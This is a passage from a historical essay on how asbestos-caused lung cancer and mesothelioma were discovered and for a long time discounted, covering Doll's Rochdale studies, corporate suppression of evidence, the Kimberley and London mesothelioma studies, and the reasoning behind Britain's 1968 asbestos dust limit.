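The evidence that scarring played a part in causing lung cancer was weaker than it looks. Most of the early cases came from autopsies of people with asbestosis, which could not have revealed cancers in people without it. Doll improved on this by choosing men according to their work, but most of them probably had asbestosis anyway. In Merewether's 1930 survey, 81 per cent of workers with at least 20 years' service had it. If the same was true of Doll's men, there was about a one in ten chance that all eleven men with lung cancer would also have asbestosis,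 even if scarring played no part in causing the cancer. The chance was probably higher, because an autopsy can reveal scarring too slight to find in a living patient.

Silicosis also raised a problem for the theory. The Kennaways quote post-mortems on white gold miners in South Africa, in which 10 of 1,438 miners with silicosis and 12 of 1,679 without it had lung cancer. Both proportions are 0.7 per cent, so scarring from silica did not seem to lead to cancer. The theory could still hold if asbestos leaves a different kind of scar, but asbestos fibres may also cause cancer and scarring separately. These possibilities are hard to tell apart because the people with the most scarring have usually breathed the most fibre.

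The theory affected workers without asbestosis, who could not claim compensation for lung cancer in Germany. Britain also required workers to have asbestosis when it accepted lung cancer for compensation, which according to Gee and Greenberg was 30 years after Doll's study.

The idea that lung cancer developed only in scarred lungs also affected prevention, because it implied that any dust limit strict enough to prevent asbestosis would prevent the cancer too. Regulators could therefore keep asbestosis as the critical effect without finding out how much dust caused cancer. This gives the masking claim some support. Asbestosis had led doctors to the cancer, but it also gave them a reason to worry about cancer only in people who already had asbestosis.

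### Smoking

Lung cancer became much more common during these years, mainly because of smoking. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) reports that recorded deaths from the disease in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. A doctor who saw lung cancer in an asbestos worker in 1922 might well have wondered about the patient's job, but by 1947 there were so many other cases that a doctor was much less likely to do so.

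Smoking cannot explain the excess of lung cancer that Doll found at Rochdale, even though nobody knew how much the workers had smoked. If smokers are ten times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer and half of all men smoke, the average man's risk is 5.5 times a non-smoker's. Even if every man in the factory smoked, the factory's rate would be only 10 divided by 5.5, or 1.8 times the national rate. Doll's men had nearly 14 times the national rate. But smoking could produce an excess of 20 or 50 per cent, so it became a serious problem for later studies of workers who had breathed less dust.

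Asbestos and smoking also multiply each other's effects on the risk of lung cancer. Gee and Greenberg cite a 1979 study in which asbestos alone increased the risk fivefold, smoking alone tenfold, and the two together more than fiftyfold. A doctor treating a smoker from an asbestos factory could reasonably blame the cigarettes, because the patient's risk would have been only a tenth as high without them. But asbestos also raised a smoker's risk about fivefold, so on these figures about four in five of the lung cancers among smokers who worked with asbestos would not have happened without it.

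### The latency lacuna at Rochdale

Doll's results mainly reflected conditions in the factory before the 1931 regulations. Someone who started work in 1933, when the regulations had only just come fully into force, did not complete 20 years until 1953, the year Turner Brothers approached Doll. Since lung cancer usually takes 20 to 25 years to appear, nobody could tell in 1955 whether the cleaner factory still caused it, and the company could blame the deaths on conditions that no longer existed.

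In 1964 Doll updated the study with John Knox, a Turner Brothers doctor, and the statistician I. D. Hill. Knox's side presented it in October at a conference in New York, and it appeared the next year in the proceedings, *Biological Effects of Asbestos* (1965), by Addingley, Anspach and colleagues. Tweedale (2007), in *The Rochdale Asbestos Cancer Studies and the Politics of Epidemiology*, quotes the study's conclusion in full. The researchers thought it possible that "the specific occupational hazards to life have been completely eliminated", but immediately added that they could not yet say so with confidence and needed more observations.

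This is much more cautious than the half of the sentence that people usually quote. According to Tweedale, the first half appealed to the company, whose doctors and technologists used the study in New York to portray an industry that was leaving its dangers behind.

The data could not support such optimism. By 1961 only 198 men had worked at the factory for 20 years or more, and the researchers could not trace everyone. Nobody who had started in 1933 or later was more than 28 years past first exposure. Selikoff's study of American insulation workers had found about seven times the normal rate of lung cancer, but the excess became statistically clear only after 25 years. Selikoff argued that Doll should have followed the Rochdale men for at least 30.

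Selikoff turned out to be right. *A mortality study among workers in an English asbestos factory*, which added eight and a half years of follow-up, covered 963 people who had first worked there in 1933 or later. It found 31 deaths from lung cancer, 1.6 times the 19.3 expected. This ratio is much lower than the one in Doll's first study, so the dust controls had probably prevented many lung cancers, but they had not eliminated the hazard. Heavy smoking might explain part of the remaining excess, but not five further deaths from mesothelioma, which smoking does not cause.

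The same argument about old conditions had returned by the late 1970s. Julian Peto, a statistician working with Doll, estimated that average dust levels at Rochdale had never exceeded 15 f/ml since 1931. Turner Brothers, which owned the factory, insisted that they had been higher, with averages of up to 26 f/ml in some jobs as late as 1972. According to Tweedale, the company argued this because high past levels would explain the current deaths and make current conditions look safe. Yet a 1968 paper on the same factory had recorded nothing above 8 f/ml.

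In 1964, the researchers took the effects of the 1931 rules as a reason to think that the lung cancer risk might have gone. This is some of the better evidence that controlling asbestosis made people too confident about lung cancer. But the researchers already knew about the risk, and their mistake, if they made one, was about its size.

### Deaths that came too early for cancer

Ozonoff argues that asbestosis could also hide lung cancer by killing people before they had time to develop it. The Kennaways' figures fit this explanation, since people who died of asbestosis between 1939 and 1944 had worked for an average of 15 years, less than the usual latency of lung cancer. But some of them must have left work well before they died, so the time since they first breathed the dust was probably longer than 15 years.

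Cleaner air can lead to more cancers by letting more workers live long enough to develop them. In a hypothetical example, one group of 1,000 workers breathes thick dust and another group of 1,000 breathes thinner dust. Anyone who does not live long enough to be at risk of lung cancer dies of asbestosis. If the thinner dust causes fewer of these early deaths, more workers in that group survive to be at risk of lung cancer.

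| | Thick dust | Less dust |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Die early of asbestosis | 600 | 100 |
| Survive long enough to be at risk of cancer | 400 | 900 |
| Survivors who get lung cancer | 10% | 5% |
| Lung cancers | 40 | 45 |
| Cancers as a share of all these deaths | 6% | 31% |

The thinner dust halves each survivor's risk of cancer, but the number of cancers rises from 40 to 45 because more than twice as many people live long enough to get one. Someone who counted only the cancers would think that dust control had failed, even though deaths from the two diseases together fall from 640 to 145. The share in the last row could mislead people even more, since it increases fivefold while the number of cancers hardly changes.

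At the New York conference, William Buchanan of the Factory Inspectorate presented British figures that resemble this last row. By the early 1960s, more than half of the men who died with asbestosis also had a tumour in the chest. The proportion was 13.2 per cent in Merewether's report for 1947, though that figure included women. We would expect this increase if dust control was allowing people with asbestosis to live longer.

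But the increase has other explanations. Lung cancer was becoming more common in the whole population, and doctors may have become better at diagnosing it. Tweedale says that much of the increase in the British data came from activities such as insulation, which the dust rules had largely neglected. The rules can hardly have caused that part of the increase by helping workers live longer.

Buchanan's figures also concern people who died with asbestosis, and they do not include the number of people who had worked with asbestos. Testing the explanation would mean following everyone who started work in a given period, including those who died or left within a few years, and comparing groups who had breathed different amounts of dust. Doll's study is not such a test, because he included only men who had worked for at least 20 years. Merewether and the German doctors found many lung cancers, so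 early death from asbestosis certainly did not hide them all. It probably hid some, but it is hard to say how many.

### What the companies knew

Much of the delay might instead have been due to companies withholding evidence. The Saranac Laboratory in New York State ran dust experiments for industrial sponsors, and its director, Leroy Gardner, could not publish his findings without their permission. In 1943 Gardner told Johns Manville, the largest American asbestos company, that 81.8 per cent of a group of mice had developed cancer after breathing chrysotile. He died before publishing the result. His successor, Arthur Vorwald, published parts of Gardner's asbestos work in 1951 but left out the mouse cancers.

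Schepers came across slides of the mice while visiting the laboratory in 1949. The mice had cancers but no asbestosis, evidence that could have challenged the idea that the cancer was a complication of scarring. He also found a file on eleven Quebec asbestos workers, nine with lung cancer and two with mesothelioma. Ivan Sabourin, the lawyer who was collecting cases among retired miners, had given Gardner the material in confidence between 1944 and 1946.

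The two company doctors in Quebec were astonished when Schepers mentioned the eleven cases. Their employers' lawyer knew more about cancer among the miners than they did. None of the three had heard about the mice. Back at Saranac, Schepers found that someone had removed the slides from the files, and Vorwald reproached him for talking about them. Vandiver Brown, Johns Manville's chief attorney, asked Schepers to withdraw the report he had written for the South African government. Schepers refused, and says that Brown flew to South Africa to try to get it back.

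We should treat some of this with caution. Schepers was writing more than 40 years later and wanted to defend Gardner's reputation. His memory was not always reliable. He names Sir Patrick Duncan as governor-general of South Africa in the late 1940s, but Duncan had died several years earlier. The epidemiologist Philip Enterline also suggested that the tumours were benign and unconnected with asbestos. Schepers based his reply on Gardner's handwritten notes, which describe some of the tumours as malignant.

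Even if Schepers is right about the tumours, the experiment may have been very small. A figure of 81.8 per cent would fit nine mice out of eleven. Gardner had designed a further study using mice that were resistant to cancer, presumably because some strains develop tumours without exposure to asbestos. The laboratory carried it out between 1951 and 1954, and found that the risk of tumours was 5.7 times as high in mice that breathed chrysotile as in those that did not.

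Work at Saranac also provides some evidence that concern with scarring diverted research from cancer. Owens-Illinois wanted to know whether dust from Kaylo, its insulation material, was harmful. Gardner wanted to find out how quickly the dust damaged the lungs, so the laboratory killed some of the animals every three months. Very few were left by the end of the experiment, when cancer would have been most likely. The researchers also tested the animals for tuberculosis. However, the Kaylo study began in 1946, three years after Gardner had reported tumours in mice to Johns Manville, so we cannot explain its design by saying that nobody had thought of cancer.

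Vorwald also told Schepers that research on asbestos and cancer was unnecessary because dust diseases of the lungs did not cause cancer. He cited a paper he had co-written in 1938, but that paper was about silica. As in the years before the 1930 survey, doctors' knowledge of silicosis hindered their understanding of asbestos.

Secrecy at Saranac cannot explain why Britain was slow to act on lung cancer. Nordmann and Sorge had already produced tumours in mice, and anyone could read Merewether's figures from 1949. Officials in London had even told South Africa, according to Schepers, that the government was drafting compensation rules for asbestos cancers, but British workers had to wait until the 1980s for them. By then officials had the evidence and failed to act on it. Secrecy probably did more harm in North America, where it kept even company doctors from learning about the cases. It also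 kept other scientists from learning of mice that had cancer without asbestosis.

Turner Brothers' directors tried to stop Doll from publishing his results, but he published them in 1955. From then on, both the company and its critics had access to good evidence that asbestos caused lung cancer. Outsiders did not learn that the company had tried to suppress this evidence until about 30 years later, and Doll's statement in an affidavit that the firm had always cooperated with him did not help.

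The company may still have influenced what Doll wrote. He revised his drafts to suggest that the regulations had removed the lung cancer hazard, and Tweedale reports a suggestion that he did so under pressure. The drafts do not show why he made the change, and he may have believed that the hazard was gone. When Tweedale asked him in 1998 whether stronger warnings could have saved lives, Doll replied that nobody in the 1950s and 1960s had thought the cancer risk was likely to be proportional to dose "down to trivial levels".

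That is a reasonable defence of Doll's judgement about small doses, but some people inside Turner & Newall were already worried about much larger ones. Bill Kerns, who succeeded Knox as the company's medical officer, resigned in 1965. He said that the dust in its factories, including Rochdale, had "appalled" him, and that the company had refused to let him publish cases of mesothelioma. The study suggesting that the hazards might have gone was published in the year he resigned.

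## The discovery of mesothelioma in Kimberley and London

Doctors discovered mesothelioma differently from lung cancer, through patients at a tuberculosis hospital in Kimberley, South Africa, few of whom had any obvious connection with asbestos. In *Diffuse Pleural Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure in the North Western Cape Province*, Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand (1960) linked 33 of these tumours to blue asbestos dust, about eighty years after the asbestos industry began.

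The delay probably had four causes: the tumour was rare, some pathologists doubted that it existed, it appeared decades after exposure, and many victims had never worked with asbestos. Papers of the time support all four, though the pathologists' doubts probably mattered least by the 1950s.

### A rare and disputed tumour

Over five years, pathologists in Johannesburg examined 10,000 lungs and found no mesotheliomas apart from those in the 1960 paper. The London Hospital diagnosed 83 between 1917 and 1964, and only ten of those patients died before 1950. A doctor could easily go for years without seeing one. But this rarity also made a cluster easier to recognise, because several mesotheliomas in one town would be much harder to put down to chance than several lung cancers.

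The dispute was about whether a malignant tumour could begin in the pleura, the lining of the lungs and chest. In 1924 the pathologist Robertson said that all malignant tumours found there had spread from cancers elsewhere in the body. Willis defended this view in a textbook of 1948 and again in 1953, as did Smart and Hinson in 1957. On the other side, Klemperer and Rabin described five pleural tumours in 1931 and were the first to call them mesotheliomas, according to a talk published by Worthington & Caron, a firm of asbestos lawyers. The tumours were confusing under a microscope because some resembled cancers of glands or surface linings, some resembled tumours of connective tissue, and most of those in the 1960 paper were a mixture. People who believed in mesothelioma explained this by saying that the cells lining the body's cavities can develop into several kinds of tissue.

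If Robertson was right, a tumour in the pleura was only a sign of another cancer, and there was no separate disease to explain. *The incidence of intrathoracic tumours in Manchester, 1868-1926* describes hospital autopsies that included a few pleural tumours of uncertain nature. Some of these may have been early asbestos cancers, because Manchester is close to Rochdale, where Turner Brothers had worked with asbestos since 1880. By the late 1950s, however, doctors in Sweden, Italy, the United States and Britain were describing tumours that began in the pleura. The dispute made old cases hard to count, but it no longer stopped doctors from diagnosing the disease.

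Latency was a bigger obstacle to the discovery, since Wagner and colleagues estimated that mesothelioma appears 20 to 40 years or more after exposure. Mining in their region began in 1893, but prospectors took up large numbers of claims only between 1916 and 1918. Most of the cancers caused by this early mining would not have appeared until around the time doctors found them.

The fourth reason is clear from the occupations of the first patients. Some kept house or worked as servants, others farmed or herded cattle, and one was an accountant. None was working at an asbestos mine. Examining miners would not have helped much. Wagner and colleagues found no mesothelioma in the lungs of 20 miners from the same asbestos field, and there was none among 24 men with asbestosis from Lydenburg, in the Transvaal. The Transvaal men had all died while still employed, most after fairly short service, probably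 too early for this cancer to develop.

### Tracing the exposure

In 1954 the South African government appointed Christopher Wagner, a young pathologist, to study asbestos at the Pneumoconiosis Research Unit in Johannesburg, a state body for research on dust diseases of the lung. *Mesothelioma and asbestos, fifty years of evidence* (Riva, Carnevale and colleagues, 2010) explains that officials wanted to know whether South African asbestos caused the diseases already known in other countries, including asbestosis. Their concern about those diseases put Wagner in a position to find mesothelioma.

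In February 1956 Wagner examined the body of a 36-year-old labourer who had worked at the gold mines. His doctors had thought he had tuberculous pleurisy. A huge gelatinous tumour filled the right side of his chest, and both lungs showed asbestosis. He came from Kuruman, in an asbestos-mining area, but nobody knew whether he had ever worked in an asbestos mine.

Meanwhile, Christopher Sleggs, who ran the hospital in Kimberley, had noticed that one group of his patients with supposed tuberculous pleurisy always died. They all came from the Asbestos Mountains, west of the town. Early in 1956 he was treating six people with greatly thickened pleura, and biopsies from two of them showed mesothelioma. He asked Paul Marchand, a chest surgeon, to take samples from other suspected cases and send them to Johannesburg. Over the next two years the three doctors found eight more cases from the region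 and five from elsewhere in the country.

The doctors suspected asbestos because the first man's lungs contained it and ten of the patients came from a hospital that served a large asbestos-mining area. The patients' notes did not support the idea, so the doctors began asking where each person had lived and worked since childhood. Gee and Greenberg describe them touring the mining districts to talk to the families and colleagues of people who had died.

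The accountant had lived in Kuruman until he was seven and had played on the waste dumps of an asbestos mill. His only later contact with the industry was auditing a mine's books. One farmer had carried asbestos by donkey wagon as a boy and had often slept on the bags. A housewife living near Johannesburg had been treated for tuberculosis for six months. Her doctors learned that she had grown up in the asbestos belt only after a biopsy showed mesothelioma. Her father, a former asbestos miner, had the same cancer, but the researchers did not obtain the details of his exposure until July 1959, a year and a half after his death.

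Exposure of this kind was common in the region. Men quarried the rock, and women and children broke the fibre out of it with small hammers. For several years Kuruman had a mill within 300 yards of its main street.

In Kimberley, tuberculosis concealed mesothelioma. Scarring in the first man's lungs, a sign of asbestosis, made Wagner think of asbestos.

### The 1960 paper

The 33 patients were 22 men and 11 women, aged 31 to 68. Twenty-eight had some connection with the Cape asbestos field, four had worked with asbestos in industry, and the relatives of the remaining patient denied any exposure. By the end of June 1960, before the paper appeared, the researchers had identified 47 cases and found a possible link with blue asbestos in 45 of them. They added these figures to the paper in a note, which is why Gee and Greenberg give the larger numbers.

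Riva and colleagues say that the paper recognised exposure at work in only eight of the 33 cases. They seem to have misread it, because eight is the number of patients whose lung tissue showed asbestosis. About half of the patients listed in the paper had mined, transported or otherwise worked with asbestos. Most of the rest had lived near a mine or mill, or on a wagon route.

The researchers fairly called their pathological evidence "not conclusive". Only ten of the samples included any lung tissue. They also had no comparison group, a serious weakness in a district where mining and cattle ranching were the only important occupations. If they had traced the childhoods of 33 local people without mesothelioma, they would have found that many of them had been exposed to asbestos too.

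The four industrial patients were especially important because, as far as the researchers could tell, none had ever been in the Cape asbestos district, so nothing else about the place could have caused their tumours. Three had insulated boilers or steam pipes, and the fourth, an upholsterer, had made fireproof clothing during the war.

The researchers had more trouble explaining why they knew of no cases near the Transvaal mines, some of which also produced blue asbestos. They suggested that large-scale mining there was too recent and that few people had lived near the mines. Riva and colleagues cite the historian Jock McCulloch, who points out that the Transvaal communities were poor and isolated and had no chest specialist like Sleggs. When doctors finally looked there in the 1980s, they found many cases. Both explanations may be right, but the second means that the lack of known cases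 was never good evidence against the link.

### The London Hospital patients

In *Mesothelioma of Pleura and Peritoneum Following Exposure to Asbestos*, Newhouse and Thompson (1965) included a comparison group, which the South African study lacked. They began with the London Hospital's 83 patients, whose diagnoses a pathologist had confirmed by re-examining the stored specimens. In 27 of them, the tumour was in the peritoneum, the lining of the abdomen.

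Almost all the patients were dead, so Hilda Thompson visited the relatives of 68 of them, mostly in the East End. Each interview lasted at least an hour. She asked about the whole family's jobs because this helped people remember events from thirty or forty years earlier. The researchers also searched the employment records of a large local asbestos factory for the patients' names, using married women's maiden names, and found 18 of the patients.

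They obtained full histories for 76 patients. For comparison, they interviewed 76 people in hospital with other diseases, nearly all at the London Hospital, and matched them to the mesothelioma patients by sex and date of birth. The figures below count each person once.

| Exposure to asbestos | Mesothelioma | Other diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Worked at the main factory or delivered to it | 19 | 1 |
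| Worked at another asbestos factory | 4 | 1 |
| Insulation and lagging | 8 | 4 |
| Handled asbestos cargo at the docks | 0 | 2 |
| Lived with an asbestos worker | 9 | 1 |
| Only lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory | 11 | 5 |
| None found | 25 | 62 |

Leaving out the neighbours, 40 of the mesothelioma patients had been exposed and 36 had not, compared with 9 and 67 in the other group. The odds of exposure were about eight times as high among people with mesothelioma, and chance would produce a difference this large in fewer than one in a thousand studies.

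Newhouse and Thompson admitted that the interviewer had known who had which disease and might have pressed some people harder than others. But exposure was probably under-reported among the mesothelioma patients, since most of their histories came from relatives, while the comparison patients could describe their own lives. One man had worked at an asbestos factory for two months in 1941, before he married, and his widow knew nothing about it. The researchers also looked at 17 patients whose original diagnosis of mesothelioma had turned out to be wrong. They traced 16 and found no exposure in any of them.

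Only 10 of the 31 people exposed at work had done jobs covered by the 1931 regulations. The others included laggers, as well as factory workers who made pipe insulation, brake linings or filters for gas masks. The regulations might not have protected them, since the ten in regulated jobs also got mesothelioma, though some of those ten had started work before the rules took effect.

### Families and neighbours

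Seven of the nine people exposed at home were women, usually wives who had washed their husbands' work clothes. For three or four years, one woman cleaned the dust off her husband, a docker who came home "white with asbestos". The other two were men whose sisters had worked at an asbestos factory when the men were boys. One of the sisters, a spinner, died of asbestosis in 1946. Her brother, who had no other known exposure, died of mesothelioma ten years later.

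The evidence about neighbours was weaker because it rested on small numbers. Of the 36 mesothelioma patients with no other exposure, 11 had lived near the factory, compared with 5 of the 67 people in the comparison group. A few more local people in the comparison group would have made the difference much less impressive. One of those five had moved to the area in 1915 and complained to the interviewer about the factory's dust.

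Evidence from Germany supports the finding. *Epidemiology of Malignant Mesothelioma in Hamburg* (Bohlig, Dabbert and colleagues, 1970) mapped 103 patients who lived in the city. Bergedorf, the district with the largest asbestos factory, had about 3 per cent of Hamburg's population but 51 of the cases. Some of the patients had worked with asbestos, and many of the cases came from Bergedorf's own hospital, which may have exaggerated the contrast. However, the researchers also searched the hospital in Harburg, another district, and none of the patients lived in that district.

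Doctors can still miss environmental exposure to asbestos. *Environmental Asbestos Exposure as a Possible Pathway to Early‐Onset Pleural Mesothelioma* (Mounouchos, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-year-old man in London who had never knowingly worked with asbestos but had spent his childhood in Kabul and Peshawar, where environmental levels are high. The paper calls mesothelioma's link with environmental exposure "less recognised" than its link with work.

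In the London study, the time from first exposure to death ranged from 16 to 55 years and averaged 37.5. Factory workers died an average of 29 years after first exposure and neighbours 49 years after. Newhouse and Thompson noted that the neighbours had probably breathed the least dust. But most of the neighbours were children when the factory opened in 1913, and the hospital diagnosed them around 1960, so their interval was bound to be close to 50 years and is not evidence that a smaller dose takes longer to cause cancer.

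Lung tissue was available for 12 of the 25 patients with no known exposure, and four of those 12 had asbestos bodies, which are fibres that the lung has coated with protein. Some of the others may never have breathed much asbestos. Late in life, Wagner estimated that at least 10 per cent of mesotheliomas arise without any exposure at work or from the environment.

### Insulation workers in New York

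Irving Selikoff started with 17 patients from one asbestos plant, 15 of whom had asbestos diseases. According to Gee and Greenberg, he could not get the company's records, so he turned to those of a trade union. In *Asbestos Exposure and Neoplasia* (1964), Selikoff, Churg and Hammond followed 632 insulation workers who had entered the trade before 1943. By the end of 1962, 255 had died, 45 of them from cancer of the lung or pleura, compared with an expected 6.6. Another 29 had died from cancer of the stomach, colon or rectum, about three times the expected number. Four men had died of mesothelioma, three of the pleura and one of the peritoneum.

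The researchers called the four deaths an "exceedingly high incidence" for such a rare tumour. *Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers* analyses a later study of 17,800 insulation workers, which found 236 mesotheliomas.

*Cancer Risk of Asbestos Exposure* breaks down the deaths that occurred at least 20 years after a man had started work. There were 253 deaths, 57 more than the 196 expected. Cancer deaths exceeded the expected number by 64, so cancer accounted for the whole excess. Asbestosis killed 12 men. In Doll's first study at Rochdale, by contrast, asbestosis and its effects on the heart and lungs had caused most of the excess deaths.

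Selikoff and colleagues described the men's exposure as relatively light and intermittent, but it was hardly trivial, because most of the long-serving insulation workers Selikoff examined had asbestosis. His study is strong evidence that asbestos was dangerous outside the factories. The London families are better evidence of the danger of very small amounts.

Gee and Greenberg say that by 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos causes mesothelioma, mainly because of these two studies, which Selikoff and Newhouse presented in New York that October. Julian Peto later said researchers had made a "stupid mistake" by concentrating on factories instead of the people who used asbestos.

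### Had anyone thought of it before 1960?

Isolated cases were in print. Cartier mentioned two mesotheliomas from a Canadian white asbestos mine in 1952, Weiss described one in a German asbestos worker in 1953, and Leicher described one of the peritoneum in 1954. McCulloch and Tweedale (2004), in *Double Standards*, add cases that Cape Asbestos and the Chief Inspector of Factories recorded in the 1940s, and say that by the early 1960s company medical files included records of several such tumours, some from the 1930s. These cases show that people had seen the tumour in asbestos workers, but not that anyone thought asbestos had caused it.

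A few researchers noticed unusually high numbers of cases. In 1943 Glatzel reported that cancers of the pleura were three to four times as common in some German and Danish seaside towns as in inland towns of the same size. Shipyards were later found to be a major source of asbestos exposure, but Bohlig and colleagues do not say whether Glatzel suspected asbestos. In 1955 Jacob and Bohlig reviewed published cases of cancer in people with asbestosis and found a disproportionate number of mesotheliomas. This pointed more directly to asbestos, but the evidence was still weak because doctors are more likely to publish a rare tumour than a common one.

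German pathologists may have gone further and proposed a cause. Riva and colleagues say that they, and Wedler in particular, suggested a link between asbestos and pleural cancer in the early 1940s. Wedler's paper was about lung cancer in people with asbestosis, so it is unclear how distinct his idea about the pleura was. Few people outside Germany took the work seriously. Riva and colleagues quote the historian Robert Proctor, who blames the caution of post-war epidemiologists and the stigma of Nazism. The 1960 paper does not cite this German research either.

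Before 1960, some researchers, at least in Germany, suspected that people with asbestosis were also prone to mesothelioma, so the cancer was not wholly an unconceived harm. For British regulators who had not heard of this suspicion, the ignorance was institutional. But nobody seems to have suggested that a few months' exposure, or a childhood near a mill, could kill someone whose lungs had no scarring. Ignorance of this risk was probably societal, and this was the risk that mattered most for dust limits.

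These findings give the masking claim some support. Jacob and Bohlig found their excess by studying people with asbestosis, and a study limited to such people could not have found the cancer in anyone else. Sleggs found it in other patients because they had come to him with a different diagnosis. But there is no sign that anyone before him had considered such cases and dismissed them because of what they knew about asbestosis.

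### The South African survey

After 1960, ignorance no longer explains why dust limits did not consider mesothelioma, because companies and officials knew about the harm. The main British companies had known slightly earlier. McCulloch and Tweedale report that Wagner visited Turner & Newall and Cape Asbestos in 1958 and told them that mesothelioma was linked to blue asbestos. In 1959, after Wagner and Sleggs spoke at a conference in Johannesburg, a newspaper there printed a story headed "Asbestos: the Killer Dust".

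The industry cooperated at first, paying two-thirds of the 12,000 rand that the Pneumoconiosis Research Unit needed for the first year of a survey. The South African Cancer Association paid the rest. Between November 1960 and February 1962 the unit surveyed 2,389 residents of four asbestos towns and X-rayed 1,018 adults, most of whom had not worked in the mines. It found asbestosis among people exposed only to the air around them. It also found four new cases of mesothelioma, about one for every 600 residents, although the cancer had been found in none of 10,000 lungs in Johannesburg.

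The mining companies' committee in the Northern Cape attacked the survey's methods and said its "underlying object" was to implicate blue asbestos. The industry and the cancer association withdrew their funding, and the research stopped. The unit gave its report only to the sponsors and the survey's working committees. According to McCulloch and Tweedale, the final 1964 version left out almost every reference to mesothelioma, although the word was still in the title.

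The unit's own papers are the best evidence that this was obstruction. In his annual report for 1962, the director gave three reasons why the survey had ended, none of them scientific: the reaction of some members of parliament and a "scare campaign" in the press, the companies' worries about recruiting labour, and their refusal to support more research. The restriction was also effective. When two doctors, Bill Harrison and Jennifer Talent, began studying mesothelioma in the same region in 1974, nobody told them that the survey existed. Both said so in interviews 25 years later. Memories can fail over that time, but the two doctors were unlikely to have forgotten a report on the subject they were researching.

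Other evidence is harder to interpret. Wagner left for Britain soon after the 1960 paper, and Riva and colleagues say the move could have been a reward for his work or an unwanted exile. Walter Smither, Cape's medical officer, toured the mines in June 1962 after reading the survey report. He confirmed that the mills were very dusty, but he belittled the researchers and suggested moving ten people with mesothelioma from Prieska to Johannesburg, away from "the area of conflict". In July he attended a meeting of the British industry's research council, where the scientists agreed that health warnings on bags of fibre were unnecessary. The minutes contain no mention of mesothelioma or South Africa. But Smither also signed, with Wagner, a letter asking British doctors to report cases of mesothelioma, which led to the national register.

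McCulloch and Tweedale argue that if the survey had been finished and published, the mining of blue and brown asbestos could have ended in the 1960s. This is possible, but the 1960 paper was already public, and the London and New York studies soon followed. British companies agreed to stop importing blue asbestos in 1970, while South African mines kept producing it into the 1990s. The survey would have added an estimate of how many ordinary residents were falling ill, which would have mattered most to those still living beside the mills.

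## The British dust limit of 1968 and the cancers it left out

In 1968 the British Occupational Hygiene Society, a professional body for people who measure and control workplace hazards, recommended a limit of 2 f/ml for white asbestos dust. It calculated the limit from data on asbestosis alone, although Doll's lung cancer study had appeared in 1955 and Wagner's paper on mesothelioma in 1960. The society did mention cancer and gave a reason for leaving it out, so Gee and Greenberg's statement that the standard did not include consideration of the cancers is true only of the calculation.

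The 1968 limit is a hard test of the masking claim because the people who set it knew about both cancers. If concern with asbestosis still led them to neglect cancer, it must have done so by affecting what they measured or how they interpreted the measurements.

### How the society arrived at 2 f/ml

Until then, the Factory Inspectorate had published an American guideline of 177 particles per cubic centimetre, according to Hansard (1982). This was the US Public Health Service's tentative limit of 1938. It was based on finding no clear cases of asbestosis among 108 workers who breathed less dust than the limit. The statistician Geoffrey Berry, who worked with the society's sub-committee on the new limit, thought this proved very little. He explained in the proceedings of a conference in Lyon, IARC (1973), that finding no cases in a small group shows only that the risk is probably low. If 3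 per cent of such workers got asbestosis, the chance of finding no cases among 108 would still be about 4 per cent.

The society found only one further set of data, from the Turner Brothers textile factory in Rochdale. It covered 290 men who were working there in 1966 and had been for at least ten years. All had started after January 1933, when the dust controls were in place. The company supplied both the medical results and the dust estimates, according to the *Revised Recommended Asbestos Standard* (1976) from NIOSH, the American government's institute for research on workplace safety.

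As its sign of harm, the sub-committee chose basal rales, which are crackling sounds heard through a stethoscope at the base of the lungs. Berry argued for using a mild condition that predicts illness, because a factory can then move the worker out of the dust before the disease gets worse. Sixteen of the 290 men had rales.

| Years worked | Men in dustier jobs | With crackles | Men in less dusty jobs | With crackles |
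|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–14 | 58 | 1 | 22 | 0 |
| 15–19 | 72 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 20–24 | 29 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 25–29 | 46 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| 30 and over | 6 | 1 | 7 | 0 |

The dustier jobs were carding, spinning and breaking up the raw fibre, where the air averaged between 11 and 15 f/ml. The weavers and plaiters in the other group breathed about 3 or 4. The sub-committee multiplied each group's average concentration by its years of work to get a dose in fibre-years, and fitted a curve relating dose to the proportion of men with crackles. It accepted a risk of 1 per cent, which corresponded on the curve to 112 fibre-years. The society rounded this to 100, or 2 f/ml over a working life of 50 years.

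The evidence was weak even for asbestosis. Only 72 men had doses below 112 fibre-years, and one of them had crackles. If the true rate at those doses had been 5 per cent, the chance of finding one case or none would still have been about one in eight. Berry calculated that the society could be 95 per cent certain that the risk was below 1 per cent only if the dose was no more than 51 fibre-years. That dose would have given a limit of about 1 f/ml, based on the same men, the same sign and the same accepted risk.

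Some of the shorter-serving men had also probably breathed enough dust to cause asbestosis, but too recently for it to have developed. In the dustier jobs, 2 of the 130 men with less than 20 years' service had crackles, compared with 13 of the 81 who had worked longer. Crackles were about ten times as common among the longer-serving men, though their dust doses were only two or three times as high. Berry also acknowledged that the data left out everyone who had quit, a problem Merewether and Price had faced in 1930.

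### What the society said about cancer

The society warned that nobody knew the quantitative relationship between asbestos exposure and cancer risk. NIOSH reports it as saying that it was therefore impossible to specify a concentration known to be free of added cancer risk. The society left cancer out because it had no figures for it, and it did not claim that 2 f/ml would prevent cancer.

This is a fair description of the evidence. Doll had counted lung cancers at Rochdale but could not say how much dust each man had breathed. The evidence on mesothelioma was weaker, since most of Newhouse and Thompson's patients had died before anyone asked about their exposure, and nobody in 1930 had measured the dust on a docker's overalls. The society could study crackles much more easily because it had living men with known jobs and, for at least some years, air measurements from their workplaces.

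Leaving a risk out of a calculation has the same effect on the result as assuming it is zero. The society could have estimated a range for lung cancer, or recommended a lower limit to allow for what it did not know. There was some pressure to do so. *Asbestos and disease*, a 2024 review, describes a debate at the time about whether the limit would protect against anything except asbestosis, and quotes a 1970 review that called safer limits "urgently necessary" on the evidence already available.

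Economics also mattered. Berry's argument for an acceptable level of risk assumed that asbestos was essential and had no effective substitute. In 1967 the *Lancet*, a medical journal, had called it "ludicrous to outlaw this valuable and often irreplaceable material" in all circumstances. Gee and Greenberg object that doctors were poorly placed to judge this, and add that many American oil refineries had used mineral wool as insulation in the 1940s and 1950s. The belief that asbestos was essential is a reason for tolerating a known risk of cancer and is unrelated to asbestosis.

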